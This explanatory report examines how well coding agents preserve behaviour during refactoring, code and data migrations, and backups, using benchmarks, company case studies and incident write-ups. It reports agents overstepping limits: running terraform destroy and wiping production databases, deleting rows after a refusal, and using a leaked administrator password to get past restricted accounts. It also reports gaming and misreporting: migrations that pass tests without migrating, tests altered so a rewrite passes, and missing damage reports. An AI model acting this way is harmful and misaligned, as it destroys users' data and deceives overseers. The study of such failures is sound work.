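Comparing two models on one benchmark is fair if they use the same agent program. Scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable, even for the same model. GPT-5.2 scored 69.6% on CodeTaste and 41.2% on SWE-Bench ProMax, even though the CodeTaste refactorings were much larger. Its CodeTaste score was higher because CodeTaste gives partial credit and SWE-Bench ProMax does not.

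None of the benchmarks shows whether agents break tests more often than people do. The human solution gets full marks by design because it serves as the model answer, and nobody gave other programmers the same description and the same few hours for comparison.

The three studies of pull requests and commits by Ferdous, Horikawa, Gong and their colleagues all draw on the same collection of agents' work, AIDev, so they are not independent samples. None of them ran the old and new versions of the code on the same inputs. Their rates therefore can't be compared with the 19% to 35% of small programs whose behavior changed in Dristi and Dwyer's experiment, or with results for migrations of whole programs.

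CodeTaste provides the most direct figures here on whether agents preserve behavior when they refactor. Even the best model failed the test requirement on about a quarter of the tasks, though these were very large refactorings and the model dates from late 2025. To measure the rate for everyday work, someone would need to sample agents' pull requests labeled "refactor", run each program before and after the change on the same inputs, and do the same for a matching sample of pull requests by people.

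## Migrating code to another language, framework or platform

A promise to migrate code has the same preservation condition as a promise to refactor it, O(after) = O(before), but a stricter change condition. The new technology must build the finished product, and the old technology must be gone from the source code and the build. If a company migrates its billing module from Python to Go, the module should no longer contain any Python and should produce the same invoices as before.

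Migration is hard partly because languages and frameworks determine many details that nobody on the project wrote down. For example, Python's `round` function turns 2.5 into 2, while Go's `math.Round` turns it into 3. A line-by-line translation of the billing module could therefore charge some customers a cent more, even though every line looks right. *CodeMeepo* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for migrating code, cites practitioners who put more effort into establishing that the new code behaves like the old than into writing it.

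### Three stages of checking

Hong and colleagues published SWE Refactor Bench, their test of whole-program migrations, in August 2026. Its 20 tasks use real open-source software. An agent receives the original program, the tools for both technologies and written instructions, and works alone for up to 6 to 30 hours, depending on the task, without internet access. The instructions state the requirements but include none of the tests. Three stages of checking follow:

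1. **Audit.** An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the old and new source code and answers between five and ten questions, such as whether the build still uses any C. It answers each question three times, and the majority counts. The migration has to pass on every question.
2. **Fixed checks.** Hong and colleagues ran the original programs on many inputs and recorded the results, which gave them 130,118 checks across the 20 tasks. The new version has to match the original on every check for its task.
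3. **Counterexample search.** Six coding agents each get both versions and one hour to find a difference that the fixed checks missed. Five of them search an assigned part of the observable interface, and the sixth can search anywhere within the task's rules.

The search is a form of differential testing in which agents choose the inputs. To reject a migration, an agent has to submit a test that passes on the original and fails on the new version, not just describe a problem, and the result has to repeat three times. The rules also exclude differences outside O, such as how a program arranges its data in memory, since an agent could almost always find one of those.

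The score for one migration is

S = g × r × (0.4 + 0.6 × s/6)

where g is 1 if the migration passes the audit and 0 if it does not, r is 1 if it passes every fixed check and 0 if it fails any, and s is the number of searching agents that found no counterexample. If four of the six find nothing, the score is 0.8. If all six find a counterexample, it is still 0.4. Because the formula multiplies the parts, correct behavior can't make up for a migration that never happened. Hong and colleagues count a migration as accepted only if it scores 1.

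### What happened in 520 attempts

Hong and colleagues tested eight AI models at various reasoning levels, for 26 combinations in total. Each combination attempted every task once, giving 520 runs. The table shows how many runs were left after each stage. A build toolchain is the set of programs that turns source code into a finished product.

| What changes | Example | Runs | Passed the audit | Also passed every fixed check | Accepted |
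|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | zlib, a compression library, from C to Java | 182 | 100 | 12 | 4 |
| Framework | Conduit, a sample website, from Vue to React | 182 | 132 | 25 | 14 |
| Platform | SQLite, a database, from ordinary operating systems to WebAssembly | 78 | 45 | 17 | 4 |
| Build toolchain | Gson, a Java library, from Maven to Gradle | 78 | 63 | 34 | 6 |
| All | | 520 | 340 | 88 | 28 |

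Only 28 runs (5.4%) passed all three stages, and 13 of the 20 tasks had no accepted solution. The most common failure, in 252 runs, was completing the migration but breaking behavior. Another 150 runs failed both the audit and the fixed checks, and 60 passed both but failed on a counterexample.

The accepted runs were mostly on easier tasks. Nine of the 14 accepted framework migrations were of the same small file-upload server, which has 803 lines of code. Three of the four accepted language migrations went from JavaScript to TypeScript, which is an extension of JavaScript. The fourth went from Go to Zig, an unrelated language.

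### Code that passes every test without a real migration

The remaining 30 runs passed every fixed check but failed the audit. Hong and colleagues call this failure "Blindness", because a score based only on tests would be the same for such a run as for a finished migration. In the extreme case, an agent does nothing and returns the original program. Less obvious cases include copying the C code into a file with a new extension, or writing a thin layer of Rust that passes every call to the old C code.

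At least five of the 30 runs that Hong and colleagues describe as having skipped the migration did a lot of work. These runs tried to move cmark, which converts Markdown text into web pages, from C to Rust, and they left no C in the build. The audit rejected them because the Rust followed the C statement by statement and kept its manual memory management. Programmers often choose Rust because its compiler can prevent memory errors, and these versions gave up that benefit.

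Those five runs did migrate cmark under the basic change condition, since the product was built from Rust and the C was gone. The audit added a requirement about how the new code should work. That requirement is reasonable if the purpose is memory safety, but it has to be written into the plan, because "migrate to Rust" doesn't include it.

A literal translation can also be a sensible first step. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes moving parts of a web browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. Kling directed two coding agents with hundreds of small prompts and produced about 25,000 lines in two weeks. The Rust imitates the C++ so that both versions produce identical output, byte for byte, which makes any difference easy to detect. Kling found no regressions in 65,359 tests, and also browsed the web with both versions running at once to compare their output.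 The project has kept the C++ for now and plans to simplify the Rust once it is ready to retire the old version. Until then, there is strong evidence that the migration meets the preservation condition, but it only partly meets the change condition.

### A lost hash and an unexpected comma

The original version of Conduit, the sample website in the framework tasks, puts the name of the current page after a # sign in the address (a hash route), so a visitor who opens `/` ends up at `/#/`. In migrations by four models, the address stayed at `/`. Each of these versions passed all but one of 21,769 checks and scored zero.

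Hong and colleagues write that this fault breaks every bookmark and shared link to the site. That would be true if the new version ignored everything after the #, because an old link to an article would then open the home page. But the failed check covers only the address `/`, so a site could fail it and still open old links correctly. Someone would have to try an old link to find out how serious the fault is.

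The fixed checks missed a difference in go-yaml, a library that reads settings files in the YAML format. The task was to move it from Go to Zig. The original recognizes this text as a date and time:

`2001-12-14T21:59:43,10Z`

The seconds in the timestamp have a comma before the decimal part instead of the usual point. go-yaml accepts this because it relies on a function in Go's standard library that allows both. The Zig version treated the same text as an ordinary string, so a program that expected a date would have received the wrong kind of value. None of the 10,271 fixed checks for this task covered a comma here, but one of the searching agents tried it.

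Whoever wrote the tests would have needed to know a detail of Go's date function that go-yaml's users may never have noticed. Agents that searched for such counterexamples often found them quickly, taking a median of 17 minutes when they succeeded.

### Whether one failed check should mean zero

Hong and colleagues defend the all-or-nothing rule because a migrated library should be a drop-in replacement. If it gives a wrong answer once in a thousand calls, some program that depends on it will break. The rule also follows from the preservation condition, which is either true or false. A high pass rate can be misleading, since a version of Conduit that passed 99% of its checks could still fail 217.

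The rule does hide large differences between failures. Of the 340 runs that passed the audit, 58% passed at least 99% of the fixed checks, but only 26% passed all of them. Eighteen runs in the whole experiment failed only one check. Five models migrated PyCryptodome, an encryption library, and passed 380 of 381 checks. The failed check was for the description on the library's public download page, which would have been blank. That is a real fault, but a maintainer could probably fix it in minutes.

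In an ordinary project, the maintainer would show the agent the failed check and ask for a correction. Hong and colleagues hid the tests, so the agents got no such feedback. The agents could compare the two versions themselves but had to guess which details would matter.

A zero is also easier to get on some tasks than on others. A small mistake is much more likely to show up in Conduit, which has about 2,300 lines of code and 21,769 checks, than in GraphHopper, a route planner with about 95,000 lines and only 113 checks.

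The rule is therefore a fair test of whether a migration is ready to use without further work, but a poor measure of how much work the agent has saved. A migration with one blank description gets the same score as one that doesn't run.

### How reliable the audit and the search are

To test the audit, two software engineering researchers judged 156 runs from six tasks without seeing the AI model's verdicts. They agreed with the audit on 140 (90%). In 14 of the 16 disagreements, the audit had rejected a migration that the human accepted. Twelve of those 14 runs also failed the fixed checks, so at most two runs in this sample missed acceptance because of the audit's strictness. The audit passed two runs that the human rejected, and the later stages rejected both.

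This is good evidence that the AI model applied the questions much as a person would. It is weaker evidence that the questions were the right ones, because the researchers used the same questions. On cmark, the human and the audit disagreed about only one of 26 runs, so the human must also have rejected at least four of the five literal translations. Each researcher judged three of the tasks alone, so there is no measure of how often two people would agree.

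The results of the counterexample search depend heavily on the models used. Two of the six agents used Claude Opus 5, and each found a counterexample in more than half of the 88 migrations that reached this stage. The other four used weaker models, and each found one in 22% to 26% of the migrations. Without the two Opus 5 agents, 46 migrations would have been accepted instead of 28. A better agent might find counterexamples in some of those 28.

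The 5.4% figure is also a poor estimate of what the best agents can do now, because it includes weaker models and low reasoning settings. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 at its second-highest reasoning setting, had five of its 20 migrations accepted and scored 47.0 out of 100, at an average cost of about $75 per task. The same model scored only 31.0 at its highest setting, though some of that difference may be chance because each task was attempted only once. The August results also leave out Claude Fable 5, which was leading SWE Atlas in June, and any models released later.

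### Migrations at Google

Companies usually divide a migration into small changes and have people review each one. In *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google*, Ziftci, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe a year of this work. Google had stored many IDs, such as customer IDs, as 32-bit integers and risked running out. Developers needed to change them to 64-bit integers throughout the code. This was not a pure migration, because the programs had to treat existing IDs as before but also accept much larger ones. Converting one type of ID by hand had previously taken about two years.

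The new system ran every night. It searched the code for places that used a number, and an AI model edited the files. Each edited file then had to pass six checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. The model returned a complete answer.
2. The edit changed more than the spacing.
3. The new file follows the language's grammar and differs in structure from the old one.
4. The model compares the two files and confirms that the change was necessary.
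5. The program still builds.
6. The project's tests pass.

Checks 2 to 4 reject edits that do nothing useful, while the tests detect broken behavior. The instructions also told the model to use numbers above ten billion in the tests. A test with a number that large will fail on the old code, whereas one that uses customer number 1 can pass before or after the migration. The tests can therefore partly check the change condition, which the tests in SWE Refactor Bench cannot do.

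A developer and then the code's owners reviewed every change. Over twelve months, three developers completed 39 of these migrations in 595 changes. The AI model wrote 36% of the changes alone, people edited the model's work in another 38%, and people wrote the remaining 26% themselves. The model accounted for 69% of the edited characters. The developers estimated that the system halved the total time, but they did not time the work, and their feedback had helped shape the system. For the two largest migrations, teams also introduced the changes gradually in live systems to watch for problems.

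Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025) report in *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* that people usually had to undo wrong or unnecessary edits the model made to the identification numbers. The model did better at moving tests from JUnit 3 to JUnit 4, two versions of a testing framework. Google migrated 5,359 files in three months and committed about 87% of the AI-written code unchanged. The speed of human review was the bottleneck.

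Google also used the system to replace Joda-Time, a library for dates and times. Joda-Time's `Interval` type includes its start time but not its end time, and Java's standard library has no direct equivalent. Google therefore instructed the model to choose a replacement that also includes the start and excludes the end. If the replacement included both, a payment at exactly midnight could count towards two days.

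### When the outputs can't match exactly

Some correct migrations can't produce identical results. Google is moving thousands of machine-learning models from TensorFlow to JAX, two frameworks that carry out the same calculations in slightly different ways. The preservation condition then needs a tolerance, which is difficult to choose because a small difference may also be a mistake. For example, batch normalization, a step in both frameworks, uses a small constant that defaults to 0.001 in TensorFlow's version and 0.00001 in the one for JAX. A programmer has to set it explicitly to keep the old behavior.

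Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration*, found that setting up a numerical comparison could be as hard as the migration itself. Instead, they had an AI judge check the new code for required features, without access to the old code. On six YouTube models, their best system included between 59% and 95% of the features on average. They note that this mainly measures whether the migration is complete, not whether it is correct. For two models, they estimate that people spent about two and five hours reviewing and repairing the AI's work, compared with 16 and 32 hours for a manual migration.

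Google's later account, *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration* (Rogers and Ranganathan, 2026), describes a program that searches numerically for the largest difference between the old and new versions of each layer, a building block of a machine-learning model. The program starts with one input and repeatedly adjusts it to increase the difference. This is another search for a counterexample, although Rogers and Ranganathan say that it mathematically verifies equivalence. The program can stop at an input where no small adjustment increases the difference, even if a very different input would give a much larger one.

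### Tests and reviewers

When code moves to another language, tests written in the old language may not be able to call it. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, avoided this problem when its developers moved it from Zig to Rust in 2026. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that the Bun team works at Anthropic and that an early version of Claude Fable 5 did much of the rewriting. Sumner, quoted by Willison (2026), explains that Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they could check both versions. This let agents do much of the initial work automatically. According to heise online's *AI Porting*, critics complained that the developers had changed some old tests so that the Rust version would pass. As in a refactoring, such edits weaken the evidence that the new code behaves like the old.

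Even a correct migration has no effect until someone accepts it. In *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg*, Corchero, Williams and colleagues (2026) followed 2,333 AI-assisted pull requests from two migrations at the financial data company. One changed the build system of C++ programs, and the other changed how Python programs are packaged. In both, ordinary software checked the results, and the AI model's own judgment never settled whether its work was correct.

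| | C++ build system | Python packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Main checks before review | Build the program and run its tests | Check the package and run a simple command |
| Pull requests | 2,039 | 294 |
| Merged | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Rejected | 8.1% | 21.8% |
| No decision after at least two months | 57.7% | 67.7% |

A Python package could pass its checks and still fail when its owners ran the program, so the owners took on more of the risk. Corchero and colleagues think this explains much of the difference in acceptance. The C++ projects were also more alike, and an engineer helped review them, so the effect of the checks alone is unclear.

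Most of the unmerged pull requests had received no decision, and neither migration had a deadline. In 34 of the 51 Python projects that rejected a pull request, the owners later completed the migration themselves, and 14 of them reused most of the AI-assisted changes.

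## Migrating data without losing any

A company that moves its billing records to a new database usually changes their form too. A date may go from 05/12/2026 to 2026-12-05, or one table of customers may become two. Comparing the old and new data character by character would report many differences that don't matter. It is more useful to say that a migration loses no data if people can recover every old record, and every distinction that matters, from the new store alone:

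O(r(m(D))) = O(D)

The observable interface contains the details of the old data that a migration must preserve. A procedure can recover them from the new data only if old data that differ in those details still differ after the migration. Splitting "Ana Silva" into a first and a last name loses nothing, because a program can join the two again. If the migration turns two different names into the same text, no procedure can recover both from the new data.

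A promise to migrate data without losing any doesn't guarantee that the programs using it will still work or that service will be uninterrupted. *A Model-Driven Approach to Database Migration with a Unified Data Model* (2026) lists three main activities in a database migration: converting the schema (the design of the tables and their columns), moving the data, and adapting the programs that use them. If nobody adapts the billing module, it may query a column that has moved and produce no invoices, even though every record is intact. A company may also close its website for a night while it copies everything without loss. Avoiding that downtime doesn't ensure that the records will be undamaged.

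### Three customers in a new table

Suppose the old table stores names of any length and amounts in euros and cents, while the new one limits names to 16 characters and stores only whole euros. Depending on their settings, some databases reject text that is too long and others cut it off.

| Customer number | Old name | Old amount owed | New name | New amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana Silva | €10.40 | Ana Silva | €10 |
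| 2 | Northern Harbour Fisheries | €20.60 | Northern Harbour | €21 |
| 3 | Northern Harbour Freight | €5.00 | Northern Harbour | €5 |

Both tables have three rows, and the amounts add up to €36 in each, because the two rounding errors cancel out. But two companies now have the same name, and nobody can work out the full names or the missing cents from the new table. Programmers have several ways to check a migration like this one:

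| Check | What it compares | Result here | A fault it would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row count | The number of records | Pass | Copying stopped after customer 2 |
| Column total | The sum of the amounts | Pass | The job skipped customer 1 and copied customer 2 twice |
| Link check | Whether every invoice refers to an existing customer | Pass | Customer 3 got a new number, but the invoices have the old one |
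| Checksum | A short code computed from all the values | Fail | Almost any changed value |
| Full comparison | Every value in every record | Fail, with four differences | Any changed value |

The link check passes because the migration kept the customer numbers. It would also pass if customers 2 and 3 had swapped numbers, in which case each would receive the other's invoices.

Checksums are quick to compare, even when the two databases are far apart, but a mismatch doesn't show which value changed. Computing a checksum for each record narrows the search. Harmless changes, such as writing 5.00 as 5 or storing the customers in a different order, also produce a mismatch, so the programmer has to put both sets of data into a common form before computing the checksums.

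A poorly chosen common form can also make a full comparison miss lost data. If the checking program rounds the old amounts to whole euros and cuts the old names to 16 characters, as the migration did, it will find no differences. This can easily happen when a programmer reuses the migration's conversion code in the check. If cents belong in O, the common form has to include them.

A programmer migrating billions of records may compare only a random sample. The arithmetic is the same as for test inputs, so if all 2,000 sampled records match, the mismatch rate could still be up to about 0.15% at 95% confidence.

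A migration can also change something outside the tables that the programmer compares. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has approval to mark invoice 4711 as paid. The update sets off a trigger, a rule that the database runs automatically when a record changes, and the trigger adds a notification that nobody approved. Someone who checks only the invoice will see the right status and miss the notification.

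Zhang and colleagues' system, EffectMatch, runs the command inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database can still cancel until the program confirms them. It lists every change within a defined area, compares that list with the changes the application approved, and cancels the transaction if they differ. If it can't confirm that the list is complete, it doesn't accept the result as a success. In one experiment, the researchers planted faults in 12 business tasks, giving 39 combinations of task and fault. EffectMatch rejected all 39 and accepted every run without a fault. The approved list has to come from somewhere other than the agent, since an agent that misunderstood the task would approve its own mistake.

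### Moving data in stages

Customers keep placing orders and paying bills while a migration is under way. Programmers therefore often move live data in stages, a method known as expand and contract. Suppose the company wants to move the amounts owed from its customer table to a new table of accounts:

1. **Add the new table.** No program uses it yet.
2. **Write to both tables.** The billing module records every change in both, but still reads only the old one.
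3. **Copy the old records.** A separate job fills in the customers whose amounts haven't changed since stage 2.
4. **Compare reads.** The module looks up each amount in both tables, uses the old answer and logs any difference.
5. **Switch over.** The module now uses the new table's answer. It keeps writing to both, so the team can switch back.
6. **Remove the old structure.** The team does this only after the new table has worked for a while.

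If the team copied the records before stage 2, a payment that arrived after the copy would reach only the old table. The copying job can also introduce an error if it reads that Ana Silva owes €10.40 just before Silva pays, then writes that amount into the new table just after the module has recorded €0. To prevent this, the job must never overwrite an existing entry. Comparing reads would reveal this mistake only for customers whose amounts somebody looks up, so the team still needs a full comparison before stage 6.

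*Living Databases* (2026) describes schema changes as often requiring significant downtime and error-prone, handwritten scripts. Developers respond by making small changes, which gradually make the schema hard to understand. Some research systems instead keep the old and new schemas available together and move records when a program needs them.

Commercial tools now automate some of the checks. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes version 8 of Prisma, a tool that manages database schemas. Each step of a migration can have a check before and after it, and Prisma labels any step that would destroy data. In the published example, Prisma confirms that a phone number column is missing, adds it, and confirms that it now exists. These checks show that the column was added, but not that the customers' other details are unchanged.

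### Why a reversal script may not bring data back

Many migration tools let programmers write a second script that reverses a schema change. If the first script removes a column of delivery notes, the second adds a column with the same name. The schema is then exactly as it was, but the column is empty. A script can also make the amounts column accept cents again, but the fisheries company will still owe €21.00 instead of €20.60. The reversal script restores only the schema, so the company needs the old table, as in stage 5, or a backup to recover the values.

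Cancelling a transaction restores the values, but only before the program confirms the changes, and not in every database. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) used scripts to make 22 typical mistakes in four databases. For one of these, they removed a table inside a transaction and then cancelled the transaction. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table, but MySQL and MariaDB did not, because they automatically confirm any open transaction before removing a table.

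This was the only mistake whose outcome differed between the databases. Once a change was final, none of the four databases could undo it without a backup. Kaya and colleagues tried three schema changes, including a migration that failed partway through, and all three permanently destroyed data wherever they applied.

### The DataTalks.Club loss

Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes how, in February 2026, Grigorev lost the database of an online course platform while moving a different website. Grigorev was moving the AI Shipping Labs site from GitHub to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, with help from the coding agent Claude Code. The work used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources such as servers and databases, and lists them in a state file.

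DataTalks.Club's course platform already ran on AWS through Terraform. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev added the new site to the same set-up, although Claude advised keeping them separate. The steps on the evening of 26 February were as follows:

1. Grigorev started the work on a new computer that didn't have the state file. Terraform therefore treated the existing resources as missing and began creating duplicates.
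2. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. The agent began deleting them with individual AWS commands.
3. Grigorev fetched the old state file so that the agent could compare the lists. The agent unpacked it over the current one, which Grigorev didn't notice.
4. The agent announced that it would run `terraform destroy` instead, which it described as "cleaner and simpler". That sounded logical to Grigorev, who let it run.
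5. The command deleted everything on the old list, including the course database, with two and a half years of homework and projects, and its automatic backups.

The course platform was never part of the migration. Moving the website did not require deleting anything, and the damage happened while the agent was cleaning up a mistake. An instruction to delete duplicates also implies keeping everything else. The individual AWS commands could do that, because each one named a resource. `terraform destroy` applied to everything listed in the state file, which the agent had just replaced. Terraform normally shows what it is about to delete and waits for approval, but according to Grigorev's timeline, the command ran with automatic approval.

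AWS recovered the data from a snapshot that was not visible in Grigorev's account. Grigorev paid for faster support, which added about 10% to the monthly bill, and AWS restored the snapshot 24 hours after the deletion. One table then contained 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev writes that AWS restored everything, but the row count is weak evidence of that without an earlier count for comparison. The nightly backup ran at 2 a.m., so if AWS restored that backup, it could not have included homework that students submitted later that day. Grigorev has since set up a daily restore test.

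### The wrong database in July 2026

Another agent emptied a live database on 28 July 2026. A developer had asked Claude Opus 5 to repair the schema of a personal project and given it access to the production database, the one that real users depend on. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares two versions of a schema, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables. The best record of the case is the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), but most of the evidence comes from the developer's own Reddit post.

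A command that only compares two schemas can still erase data. Older versions of Prisma worked out what a schema should look like by rebuilding it in a disposable "shadow" database, which, Madden explains, they wiped at the start of every run without asking. The agent had entered the production database's address as the shadow database's address.

A Russian news report, Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026), adds that Prisma rebuilt the tables from outdated migration files. Two tables were missing from those files, so Prisma did not recreate them. The lost data included users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Within minutes, the agent told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

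Madden argues that cases like this are failures of tools rather than agents. The argument serves the post's purpose of promoting Prisma 8, which has no shadow database, but it fits this case fairly well. A human could also have pasted the wrong address, and the old tool would have wiped that database too. Prisma 8 also records each database's schema version and won't run a migration that starts from a different one. This would prevent some mix-ups, but test and production databases often have the same version.

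### What decides how much damage a mistake does

The scripted mistakes were half of the November 2026 study by Kaya and colleagues. In the other half, AI agents worked on nine database systems in 9,468 trials. The agents ran on small open models, mostly with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The setting was a fictional shop with separate production and test data.

The main comparison used 12 tasks. Four were simple controls, such as marking an order as shipped. Each of the other eight contained a hazard that the instructions didn't mention. For example, one asked the agent to clean up the test data, and another said the disk was nearly full. Every 50th production record was protected. A trial counted as a loss if the agent deleted or altered a protected record without good reason and the database's own undo features couldn't restore it.

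The table shows results for four models. The first two columns of figures are for standard settings. In the last column, the agent's account had only the permissions that the database's makers recommend for an ordinary application or, for Kafka, the researchers' own version of these.

| Database | Any protected record lost | Original records lost | Original records lost, restricted account |
|---|---|---|---|
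| Cassandra | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | About 6% | Not applicable |

The first two columns differ because 215 of the 392 losses affected only a backup copy of the orders table. In most of those trials, the agent was following an instruction to remove everything that wasn't on a list, and the list didn't include the backup. A person might have asked about the backup before removing it.

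Agents working on Cassandra made destructive mistakes in 14% of trials, about as often as those working on PostgreSQL. Cassandra still had the best result because it takes a snapshot before it empties or removes a table. ClickHouse keeps a removed table for eight minutes, so somebody who notices in time can undo the removal. The researchers tested this within seconds of the removal.

Restricting the agent's account helped only where it blocked the command that did the damage. On Valkey, most losses came from commands that empty a whole database, and the restricted account couldn't run them. On PostgreSQL and MySQL, the restricted account couldn't remove or empty tables, but it could still delete rows. When the disk was nearly full, some agents responded to a refusal by deleting the rows instead, in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

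In the mistake closest to the July incident, a script ran a clean-up meant for test data on production data. None of the protections that Kaya and colleagues tried, including a restricted account and a filter for dangerous commands, prevented this, because the account was allowed to delete rows in both places. The layout of the data also mattered. On Valkey, every connection started in the production database, and in 23 trials the agent emptied it after failing to switch to the test database.

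The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of database. With standard settings, the share of trials with a permanent loss ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% across the four models and from 0% to 15.5% across the nine databases. The study's results aren't enough to determine which matters more.

Some agents also got around their restrictions. The researchers had left an administrator's password in one of the tables. Agents with restricted accounts saw it in 106 trials and used it in 24, usually to make a schema change that the database had just refused. An agent following a plan to "migrate the orders table" may therefore look for more access than its owner meant to give it.

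An agent's final report is also poor evidence of what it changed. In at least 20% of the trials where an agent did damage, it left no usable account of the damage, mostly because it ran out of turns before writing one. Kaya and colleagues advise operators to compare the database before and after the work instead of relying on the report.

### Whether anyone has measured a failure rate

No study here measures how often agents lose data in real migrations. The percentages from Kaya and colleagues come from testing small models on tasks the researchers designed to induce mistakes. Larger models may do better, though SABER, a benchmark of coding agents that the paper cites, found little difference between models of 9 billion and 397 billion parameters. Every model it tested took harmful actions in more than 54% of cases.

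Other benchmarks measure different work. *A Hybrid Dependency-Aware Framework for Task Decomposition and Dynamic Agent Generation* (2026) reports on the migration of 1,006 files of database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL, of which 380 (37.8%) ran afterward. This result doesn't show whether any records were lost, or even whether the 380 files gave the right answers. *MCPMark* (2025) tests agents on 127 office and programming tasks, of which 21 use PostgreSQL.

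The most demanding test of database work is *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), in which an agent has to find the cause of a fault in a running PostgreSQL database and repair it. Eight AI systems tried each of the 106 scenarios once. They repaired the fault in 19.6% of runs but did so safely in only 12.4%, so roughly a third of the successful repairs broke a safety rule. The best system made a safe repair in 17.9% of scenarios, compared with 93.4% for human database administrators. *DiagDBench* (2026), a newer benchmark with 454 test cases, also found that agents persistently struggled with this kind of work. Repairing a faulty database is probably harder than a planned migration, so these figures are a poor estimate for migrations too.

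Reported incidents can't show how often agents lose data in migrations, because nobody knows how many migrations agents have completed without trouble. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that there is little evidence about how common such failures are, and that even strong benchmark results "do not establish a production incident rate". Reported incidents are also skewed toward losses that are easy to notice. A developer notices an empty database within minutes and may write about it the same day, but a company might not notice for years that a migration had cut two customers' names to 16 characters.

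## Backing up and rolling back

If a company discovers years later that a migration cut two customers' names short, it can recover them only from an old copy. To back up is to promise that such a copy will work when somebody needs it. A programmer can check a refactoring or a migration as soon as the work ends, but to check a backup, they must first rebuild the system from it. A backup command can finish without an error and still leave an empty file, or one that needs a password stored only on the lost server.

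A backup can also stop working. One made in March may be useless in September because the company has since upgraded its database software or lost the encryption key, so someone has to repeat the check from time to time. A refactored billing module that matches the old one today doesn't need repeated checks if nobody changes anything.

### Five parts of the promise

The promise has five parts, and a backup that meets only four of them can still be worthless. The table applies all five to a billing database.

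| The copy must | Example of a failure | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Be complete | It contains the customers but not the tax settings | Rebuild the whole system from the copy alone |
| Capture one moment | It contains a payment, but the customer's balance still includes the debt | Recalculate every balance from the invoices and payments |
| Be recent enough | Its newest order is three months old | Look up the time of the newest record |
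| Be quick enough to restore | The download takes two days | Time a full restore |
| Survive whatever destroys the original | Both are on the same disk | List the people, programs and accidents that could delete each one |

Copying a large database takes time, and the data can change before the copy is finished. Suppose a backup program copies the balances at 2:00 and the payments at 2:10, and at 2:05 Ana Silva pays the €10.40 she owes. The copy will include her payment but still show that she owes €10.40, a combination that never existed in the real database. Many databases prevent this by letting the backup program read everything as it stood at a single moment.

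Engineers call the moment to which a restore returns the data the recovery point, and the time until the system works again the recovery time. Companies usually set a target for each. If a backup starts every T hours, takes d hours and records the data as they stood when it started, the company can lose up to

T + d

hours of work. The worst case is a failure just before a backup finishes, which leaves only the previous one. For a nightly backup that takes two hours, the limit is 26 hours. If the last k backups failed and nobody noticed, it rises to (k + 1)T + d, so 30 bad nights in a row would put a month of orders at risk.

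Recovery time depends partly on the amount of data. Ten terabytes take almost 28 hours to copy at 100 megabytes a second, and finding the backup adds to that time.

### A restore test

A restore test checks most of these parts at once. For the billing database, it could go like this:

1. **Record the original.** When the backup starts, the programmer saves the row count and a checksum for each table, taken at the same moment as the copy. The live database will soon be different, so it is no use as a standard later.
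2. **Prepare an empty server.** It must have no connection to the live database and no way to send email or charge cards.
3. **Start a clock and fetch the copy.** The programmer uses only passwords and instructions that would survive the loss of the original.
4. **Restore the data and start the billing module.**
5. **Compare.** The row counts and checksums should match the saved ones, and every balance should agree with the customer's invoices and payments. The module should also reproduce last month's invoices exactly as customers received them.
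6. **Stop the clock.** The programmer notes how long the restore took and the time of the newest record.

The isolation in step 2 prevents a false pass. If the restored module still has the live database's address in its settings, it will produce correct invoices even when the backup is empty. It might also email last month's bills to everyone again.

Quicker checks, such as opening the file or restoring a single table, catch some faults. But even a full test restore is weak evidence that the backup would survive whatever destroys the original, because the original is still intact during the test. An engineer can check this by making a dummy backup and confirming that an attempt to delete it with the coding agent's access fails.

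### GitLab's backups in 2017

GitLab.com, a site that hosts software projects, was supposed to have several kinds of backup when it lost its main database on 31 January 2017. According to the company's post-mortem (GitLab, 2017), an engineer was trying to restart replication, which keeps a second database server up to date with the first. The engineer meant to empty the data directory on the second server but ran the command on the first. The engineer stopped it after a second or two, but it had already deleted about 300 GB.

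The staff then looked for a backup. The table combines GitLab's notes from that night with a list published by InfoQ (2017).

| Copy | What the staff found |
|---|---|
| Daily database backup | Files of a few bytes, apparently because the backup program was the wrong version |
| Copies in Amazon's S3 storage | Empty |
| Disk snapshots in Microsoft's Azure cloud | Not running on the database servers |
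| Snapshot on the company's own servers | One from six hours earlier, which an engineer had made by hand for other work |

The company restored that last snapshot, and the site was back about 18 hours after the database went down. *Postmortem of GitLab Database Outage of January 31* estimates that the loss affected roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts. The missing changes covered the 6 hours and 40 minutes from 17:20 to midnight. Routine snapshots ran only once a day, so without the engineer's unrelated work the gap could have been much longer.

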